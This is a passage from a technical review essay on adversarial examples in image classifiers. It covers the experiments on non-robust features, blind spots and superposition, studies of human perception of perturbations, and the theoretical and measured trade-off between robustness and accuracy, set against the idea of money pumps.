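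But the benefit disappeared against stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues think the non-robust features had come back. When they used the network trained on the robustified set to build another set, the pictures looked much like those made with an ordinary network. A robust feature may itself be built from many brittle ones, so a network trained on cleaned data can still learn to predict the same labels in a brittle way.

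### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, leaving only non-robust features to learn from.

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and choose a new class for it, say "deer".
3. Perturb the picture slightly until the network labels it "deer". To people it still shows a cat.
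4. Put the perturbed picture in a new training set with the label "deer".
5. Train a second network from scratch on the new set, then test it on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

The researchers chose the new class in two ways. With random relabelling, each picture gets a class drawn at random. With fixed relabelling, all pictures from one class get the same wrong label. For instance, every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer is labelled "dog". Besides CIFAR-10, they used restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad classes. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on restricted ImageNet.

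| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed relabelling, every image labelled "deer" in the second network's training set was a perturbed cat. If the network had relied on visible shapes, it would have labelled the cats in the test set "deer" and scored close to zero. If the perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the second might have learned to respond to that quirk, but this would not have helped it classify ordinary photographs of deer. It classified ordinary pictures correctly far more often than chance, so the perturbations added to the cats must have contained real information about deer that is also present in ordinary photographs of them.

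Random relabelling gives weaker evidence because the perturbations can add some robust information. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature is uncorrelated with the labels, but perturbing each picture towards its new label raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1 on average. A network can learn from this slight correlation. If every cat is instead relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same perturbation only raises the correlation from −1 to −0.9, so the feature still indicates the opposite of the new label.

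*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leakage on CIFAR-10 with a linear model limited to ten robust features. After random relabelling, the model scored 23.5% on the ordinary test pictures. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since a more complex model might extract more. After fixed relabelling, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Leaked robust features can therefore explain part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign that they explain any of the 43.7%.

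Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace briefly trained a network, until it classified 63.1% of the test pictures correctly, and used it to label the training pictures. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 pictures that it had labelled wrongly, without perturbing them. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test set correctly.

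Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which training one network on another's answers transfers what the other has learned. Even wrong answers contain information about how the first network classifies. In another experiment, Wallace used a handwritten-digit classifier to label pictures of clothing as digits. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then classified real handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

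Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network must be learning useful features from the first, because it does well on the test set. A half-trained network may label a horse on grass as a "frog" because it associates green with frogs. The next network learns the same association, which helps it classify real frogs. This seems right, and it explains why the perturbations mattered in the original experiment. Wallace's pictures already contained the misleading cues. But in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the first network classified nearly all its pictures correctly before the attack, so the cues for the wrong class had to come from the perturbation.

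### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that attacks can also work without such cues. The method uses a target network and ten others of the same design, each trained from a different random start. It searches for a perturbation that makes the target give a chosen wrong label while the other ten still give the right one. Nakkiran repeated the fixed relabelling with these perturbations and with standard ones. Both kinds changed each pixel value by at most 8/255.

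| | Standard perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attack also succeeds on a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network gives test pictures their correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network gives test pictures the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

When trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned the visible shapes and called cats "deer", as they were labelled in training. These perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but contained nothing that helps to recognise a deer. The result is also evidence against distillation as a complete explanation, because the labels again matched a trained network's answers, yet the new network did not recover what that network had learned.

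Even with the standard perturbations, accuracy was lower here than in the original experiment, 23.7% against 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% when they repeated it, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported 21.9%. The figure depends on the set-up, but all four are well above the 10% expected from guessing, and even further above what a network that had learned only the visible shapes would score.

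An artificial example from Nakkiran shows how a blind spot can arise when the data contain no brittle evidence. A network has to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can do this perfectly even when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.9. Nakkiran mislabelled one in ten of 10,000 pictures and trained a deep network on them until it had memorised almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing pixels by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, which shows that overfitting to the wrong labels had caused the weakness.

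Engstrom and colleagues accept all of this. They claimed only that fixing the quirks will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from real features. They also link these features to transfer, where an attack made for one network fools another. In the original study, Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on relabelled pictures. The kinds that learned the most were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, because they do not transfer and networks learn nothing useful from them.

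Crawford and colleagues measure transfer for individual pictures. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and compare the copies' average output on the original picture and on the perturbed one. They divide this difference by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures with the original label and ordinary pictures with the label the attack produced. A result near 1 means the copies also respond as if the picture had changed class. A result near 0 means the attack found a weakness specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

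The share of successful attacks that are mostly bugs depends on how strong the attack is. The table shows this share for CIFAR-10, counting attacks that scored below 0.10 as mostly bugs.

| Limit on changes | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

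A tester who tries only the weakest attacks on an ordinary network will therefore find mostly quirks, while one who allows changes of up to 8/255 will find almost none. Crawford and colleagues also found a check that takes less work: applying the same kinds of small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

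The two kinds respond to different repairs. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the error. Against attacks limited to changes of 1/255, it cut the share of bugs among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the network's features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average change of 0.013 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) with or without the method, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

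Springer and colleagues tested whether non-robust features, which are real but brittle, are odd regularities in the data unrelated to anything people recognise, or small parts of familiar patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, where only non-robust features help, and tested them on robustified pictures, where only robust features help. If the two sorts of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than chance. After fixed relabelling, the networks scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the chance rate. So at least some non-robust features are tied to interpretable patterns.

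### Interference between features that share neurons

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for the cause inside the network in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, an arrangement called superposition, some directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others.

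The overlaps do little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together. If 50 features each overlap with "deer" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the reading for "deer", even though each feature contributes only 0.005. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear classifier, applied to features inside the network.

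Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. When most features are absent from most inputs, such a model packs more of them into the same units. They trained 30 models, varying how often features were absent. Models that packed features more densely were more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which makes models more robust, also reduced the packing.

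For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They estimated superposition in versions with different amounts of adversarial training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations from a few features. Its errors were smaller on the more robust versions, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated more features than ordinary pictures did. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong many-step attack, but only to 128 under a simple one-step attack.

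This doesn't show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 robust. Adversarial training may make a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store in superposition and fewer for an attacker to exploit. Superposition and vulnerability would then both fall, even if superposition didn't cause the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they cannot say how much superposition contributes.

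Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) run a cleaner test using an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum, so the correct label can be recalculated after every perturbation. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any perturbation that changed the network's label also changed the correct one. Attacks did succeed when the layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes.

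They also derived the form of the best attack. The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to get its hidden activations, then scores each class by comparing the activations with a vector for that class. The best perturbation for moving the answer from class j to class k is proportional to Wᵀ(v_k − v_j), where v_j and v_k are the two class vectors. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Every input in this task is real evidence for its own class, so crowding alone is enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues stress that crowding isn't necessary, since other weaknesses can have the same effect.

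Their results also weaken the measurement by Crawford and colleagues, which treats transfer of attacks among copies of a network as a sign of a real feature in the data. When the features in the training data were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features strongly tended to occur together, all the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Copies may therefore share a mistake because they share an arrangement, even if the picture contains no real evidence for the wrong class.

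Learning from relabelled pictures is a stricter test because the perturbations must help classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis believe that superposition can also explain how models learn from these pictures, though their experiments do not test this. In their view, an attack that works through overlaps activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

In real image classifiers, the evidence for interference is strongest when features share few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The networks with two dimensions classified 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for those with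 ten. Features can also end up sharing few dimensions without a narrow layer. When the researchers penalised large weights more heavily, the network used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Brittle cues that mislead without an attacker

A cue that matches the label on 95% of pictures misleads on the other 5%, even if nobody has tampered with them. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by comparing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ordinary network was more accurate overall (76.2% against 70.4%), but it got 2,140 unaltered pictures (4.3%) wrong that the adversarially trained network got right. Those pictures make up about 18% of the ordinary network's errors.

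Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", fine-grained patterns that point to the wrong label. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the 2,140 pictures correctly. On pictures that both networks had classified correctly, the same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. But when they transplanted the fine detail onto other pictures, only 0.17% of the results received the source picture's wrong label, so they conclude that a jammer works only in combination with the layout of its own picture.

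Part of this could be chance. The researchers selected pictures that the ordinary network had got wrong, so any change to those pictures could only raise its score. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starts also disagree on some pictures, and comparing them would show how much disagreement to expect without any jammers. Cropping 2% from the edges also changed the list of affected pictures, removing 738 of the 2,140 and adding 873 others. This turnover would be expected if many of the pictures were close calls, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was only about 52%. Zhang and colleagues instead see the turnover as a sign that the weakness belongs to the network and the data together and moves from picture to picture. The filtering result still suggests that fine detail contributes to some errors on ordinary photographs, but the share is uncertain.

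### What the network gets wrong in each case

If the perturbation uses a real feature, the faint pattern is present in the altered cat image and usually does indicate the class the network predicts. The network's error is to classify the image as if nobody would add the pattern on purpose. The trader who took a painted copper bar for gold made the same kind of mistake by relying on colour, which is good evidence of gold unless somebody is painting the bars.

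If the error comes from a blind spot, the altered picture contains nothing that is associated with real deer, and another network trained on the same photographs would usually still label it a cat. If the error comes from interference, the picture need not contain evidence for "deer" either, because many weak activations inside the network can add up to a strong one.

All three are false beliefs, and none is a reason to doubt the network's preferences. But they need different repairs, and the experiments above can help distinguish them.

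| | Real but forgeable cue | Blind spot | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do fresh copies make the same mistake? | often | rarely | if they arrange their features alike |
| Can a new network learn from the relabelled pictures? | yes | no | possibly, but untested |
| What might help? | making the network rely less on the cue | less overfitting, smoother training | more room for each feature |

Making a classifier rely less on a real cue discards evidence, so it can lower standard accuracy. A blind spot can be removed without lowering accuracy, as Nakkiran did by stopping training early. One attack may also combine several causes. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based attacks to lie on a continuum, and a perturbation that exploits overlaps may also add some real evidence.

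### By whose standard it is a mistake

In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a sum determines the correct answer, but photographs have no such rule. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* notes that a perturbed picture is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so it is hard to say what it truly shows. Judging the network by the label people give the original assumes that a small change cannot alter the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes count as small, and a network trained only to predict labels need not be insensitive to the same changes.

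If the same perturbations also swayed people, the human standard would be less clear-cut. The experiment on time-limited viewers tested this with 38 people. The researchers added a layer to each of ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the human eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. People saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of random patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice but too little to change which class someone with time to look would choose.

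Any visible noise might make people less accurate, so some pictures carried the same perturbation turned upside down as a control. In another condition, both possible answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Loss of picture quality alone could not explain a preference for "dog" in that case. The researchers found that perturbations that transfer well between networks influence the choices of people who see the picture only briefly.

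*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle perturbations also influence people. This doesn't mean people are as easily fooled as networks. A perturbation can make a network confidently label an elephant as a clock, while a person might well dismiss the same perturbation as a flaw in the image.

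Other experiments test whether people can predict how a network will label a picture. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people's guesses reliably agreed with the network's labels, even for pictures that looked like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and pictures. It fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and of possible answers. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even a correct guess doesn't show that the person was fooled, since someone can see why a network would label a picture "clock" and still see an elephant.

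Perturbations also influence people who see the images briefly. This fits the idea that some perturbations carry real evidence, since a pattern that made only one network answer "dog" would be unlikely to push people towards "dog" as well. The effect also shows that people's answers depend on how long they look. Someone who calls a perturbed cat a dog after 63 milliseconds would call it a cat with more time. The classifier is judged against that slower answer, although it usually processes the picture in a single pass.

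## Image classifiers: measuring the cost of robustness

Making a classifier ignore cues that are predictive but forgeable can lower its standard accuracy, and engineers want to know by how much. The answer also affects what we can infer from exploitation, because if the most accurate possible classifier is easy to exploit, an attacker's success does not show that a system's preferences are incoherent.

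### Measuring robustness and training for it

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than standard accuracy because it depends on the worst allowed change to each picture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network.

Researchers therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for robust accuracy. An attack that flips a label proves that the classifier is not robust on that picture, so the share of pictures still labelled correctly after a set of attacks is the upper limit. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change can flip the label, so the share of pictures with correct, certified labels is the lower limit. Suppose a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 pictures correctly, the best known attack flips 180 of those labels, and certificates cover 600 of them. Its robust accuracy is then between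 60% and 75%. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative.

Most published figures for robust accuracy are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses a combination of four attacks called AutoAttack and invites outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step to a trained network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. On a small network, this step raised robust accuracy from 51.56% to 55.26% against an attack designed to get around it, a smaller gain than against a standard attack.

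Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L as small as possible over pictures x and their labels y:

minimise over θ: E[L(x, y; θ)]

Adversarial training puts the worst change δ from the perturbation set Δ inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

In practice, the training program only approximates the worst change:

1. Start with a small random change to a training picture.
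2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat step 2, typically ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting picture, then attack the next pictures with the updated network.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much compute.

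*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measures how this training affects standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each row of the table uses the same limit for training and testing.

| Limit on changes | Ordinary training: standard | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: standard | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
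| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing ordinary pictures into the training didn't remove the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. At 8/255, a half-and-half mixture raised standard accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits, because the altered pictures worked like extra data. This benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

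### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues explain the drop with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each input also has many weak features, say 10,000, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 1.

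A single weak feature barely predicts the label, since its sign matches only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 features has the same mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it is off by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 or from −1 to −0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

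| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination for unaltered inputs | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last classifier uses Bayes' rule, which here means adding 2.94 times the strong feature to 600 times the average and taking the sign of the total. The second term is typically about 18 or −18, so the strong feature rarely decides the label.

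No classifier, however complex, can avoid the trade-off in this model. A classifier with a standard error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19 × e, where 19 is 0.95/0.05. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The bound holds because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In some inputs, the strong feature indicates one label and the weak features come from the distribution for the other. Without an attacker, these make up 5% of inputs and the weak features are right, while under attack they make up 95% and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish attacked inputs of this kind from unattacked ones, so it must follow the strong feature in the same fraction q of them. This adds 0.05q to its standard error and 0.95q to its robust accuracy,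 which is 19 times as much.

On the other inputs, both kinds of feature indicate the same label. Under attack that label is wrong, so the classifier is correct only if it predicts the opposite label. Doing so on a fraction r of these inputs adds 0.95r to its standard error and only 0.05r to its robust accuracy. Over both kinds of input together, the classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times its standard error.

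More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that if the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04 × y, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same classifier gives the weak features zero weight.

### An optimal classifier that loses almost every time

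The combination with the lowest possible error rate on unaltered inputs weighs its evidence by Bayes' rule, and its only preference is for right labels over wrong ones. Nobody could run a money pump or Dutch book against it. But someone who alters the inputs and bets against its labels at even odds will win more than 99% of the bets. Being exploitable in this broad sense therefore doesn't show that an agent is incoherent.

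All three tests point to a false belief. The attacker has to know the true label to push the features away from it. If the classifier learned that the weak features were no longer reliable, it could switch to the strong feature and be right 95% of the time, with no change in its preferences. Its forecasts are also very inaccurate, because it typically assigns more than 99.99% probability to labels that are almost always wrong.

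This classifier minimises expected loss only if no attacker alters its inputs. When an attacker does, the fault lies in an assumption about where the inputs come from, which is a belief. Adversarial training changes that assumption and keeps the same loss function. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, note that mathematicians have studied adversarial training as distributionally robust optimisation, which means minimising the expected loss under the worst of a set of possible data distributions.

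The objection is also weaker when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker alters a known share a of the inputs, but the classifier can't distinguish them from the rest. The strong and weak features then disagree in two cases. In 0.05 × (1 − a) of all inputs, the input is unaltered and the strong feature is wrong. In 0.95 × a, the attacker has reversed the weak features and the strong feature is right. Following the weak features is better when the first case is more common, which is true whenever a is below 5%.

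At an attack rate of 1%, the best policy is therefore still to follow the weak features, which gets about 99% of all inputs right instead of 95%. When the features clearly disagree, the classifier gives the weak features' label a probability of about 84%, and that label is right about 84% of the time. Its probabilities are accurate across all inputs, but its guesses on the altered ones are nearly all wrong, even though it has true beliefs about the attacker and coherent preferences.

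*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes the same temptation for designers. Most street signs a self-driving car encounters are ordinary, so if robustness reduces accuracy, the designer may choose the more accurate classifier over the robust one. But the designer should also consider how much harm each mistake does. If a mistake on an altered input does ten times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the threshold in the example falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The attack rate may also rise above 1%, because attackers have a reason to return to a system they can beat.

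### Whether photographs force the same choice

The model proves that some data force a trade-off, but not that photographs do. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two kinds of error involved:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that is close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the label. The researchers used this split to design a training method called TRADES, which adds a penalty when a small change to a picture alters the network's output. An adjustable weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability.

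They also give an example with an extreme trade-off. Inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with the correct label alternating from one stripe to the next, and an attacker can move any point by up to ε. The most accurate classifier has no natural error but a boundary error of 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower even though it ignores its input. However, the attacker in this example moves points into stripes where the opposite label is correct. The most accurate classifier labels the moved points correctly, and this counts as a mistake only because robust error is defined by the original label.

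Yang and colleagues checked whether image classes are this close together. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest pair of training pictures with different labels. They left out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

| Dataset | Usual limit on changes | Smallest distance between classes |
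|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each picture by the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks smaller than r. Such an attack leaves the picture less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on attack size. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the model of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its normal distributions overlap.

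The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers a finite collection of pictures, while the theorem is about every picture that could occur. A finite sample from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same check. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs with different labels will almost always differ by several units in at least one feature. Even among 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, far more than the attack size of 0.06. The trade-off would still be just as severe, because the sample gives too little information about where new inputs will fall. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

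In their experiments, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on about 93% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures but only 43.5% of the test pictures. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from overfitting, which better training could reduce. On house numbers, combining TRADES with dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point to another avoidable loss in *Robust Alignment*. For training pictures that even a very weak attack could flip, using weaker attacks in training improved standard accuracy and hardly changed robustness.

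The newest theoretical result, from October 2026, gives the optimists limited support. Morris and colleagues compare the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the most robust one, assuming that a boundary can take any shape. If the attacker can move each input by up to ε, the two boundaries differ by at most a constant times √ε when the most accurate boundary may have corners, and by at most a constant times ε when it is smooth. In both cases, the gap shrinks to zero as ε does.

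This bound limits only the distance between the two boundaries. The error rate could still be high, because many pictures may lie in the narrow strip between them. For pictures with 3,072 pixel values and ε at 8/255, the version for finite data requires a number of examples that has more than 6,900 digits. Morris and colleagues describe the earlier trade-off as a result about linear classifiers, and they cite Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than accuracy. But the earlier trade-off's bound of 19 × e applies to all classifiers, including more flexible ones. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume smoothly varying data, while the strong feature in the earlier model takes only two values.

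*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for the family of distributions it studies, adversarial training adds a fixed amount of standard error even with infinite data, except in one special case. Whether a trade-off is inherent therefore depends on the data, and nobody has shown which of these data models is closest to real photographs.

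### What robustness costs at present

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the *RobustBench* ranking with networks that had no adversarial training. The gaps in the table show how many percentage points lower the robust models' standard accuracy was on average.

| Data and limit on changes | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
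|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

In the second row, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which makes the attack weaker. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. The gaps only roughly measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. About half of the comparisons use a similar network design because no figure exists for the exact one, and the ordinary networks come from papers with different training recipes. Some of the robust models were also trained on extra data, which may make the reduction look smaller.

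The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary model has 99.5% standard accuracy. In the terms used by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, the robust model's natural error is 6.4% and its boundary error is about 18.3%.

The last column applies the earlier calculation about rare attacks to these figures. It gives a rough estimate of how common attacks must be for the most robust model to get more pictures right overall than the best ordinary one. The estimate assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that an ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, which is close to what happens in experiments at 8/255.

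| Dataset | Best ordinary model: standard | Most robust model: standard | Most robust model: robust | Attack rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32% |

The robust model would label more images correctly than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy, a typical figure for the matched designs, once the attack rate exceeded about 3%. Below these rates, a designer who fully understands adversarial examples and wants only to maximize correct labels would still choose the exploitable model.

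The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reported a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wang replaced the last step of a model by Bartoldson and colleagues with one that compares a picture's internal features with typical features for each class. This raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered standard accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The result can't be compared directly with the ranking, because Wang tested on a quarter of the test pictures and used a different set of attacks. Standard attacks would have made the new model look more robust than it is, because its last step makes sudden jumps that hide the best direction of attack.

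Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap by themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and extrapolated the trend. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They also estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time running for about 3,000 years.

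In a small test, people scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. Roughly one in ten of these pictures no longer fits its original label, so people get it "wrong" too. As in the example with the stripes, part of the measured robust error is not really error. The model with 75.28% robust accuracy is nearly 25 points short of a perfect score but only about 15 points short of people.

### Whether removing a money pump costs anything

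An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can escape the money pump by reversing one of these preferences. If it comes to prefer A to C, it refuses the first trade, keeps A and saves the three fees. The table compares this repair with the repair for the classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

| | Nobody exploits it | Someone exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with circular preferences | keeps A | has A, but is 3 poorer |
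| Same agent after the repair | keeps A | keeps A |
| Most accurate classifier | 99.95% correct | 0.6% correct |
| Classifier using only the strong feature | 95% correct | 95% correct |

The repaired agent does at least as well in both columns, while the robust classifier does worse in the first. By definition, a money-pumped agent pays to end up with something it could have kept for free, so another course of action would have left it better off whatever the state of the world. For the classifier, the better choice depends on whether an attacker is present.

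Repairing the agent's preferences changes some of its choices. It used to accept a single free swap of A for C and now refuses, which is a loss by the preference it has given up. But we can't use its old preferences to show that it is worse off overall, because they ranked every option below some other option. Thornley's policy for agents with gaps in their preferences also leaves them no worse off by their own standards.

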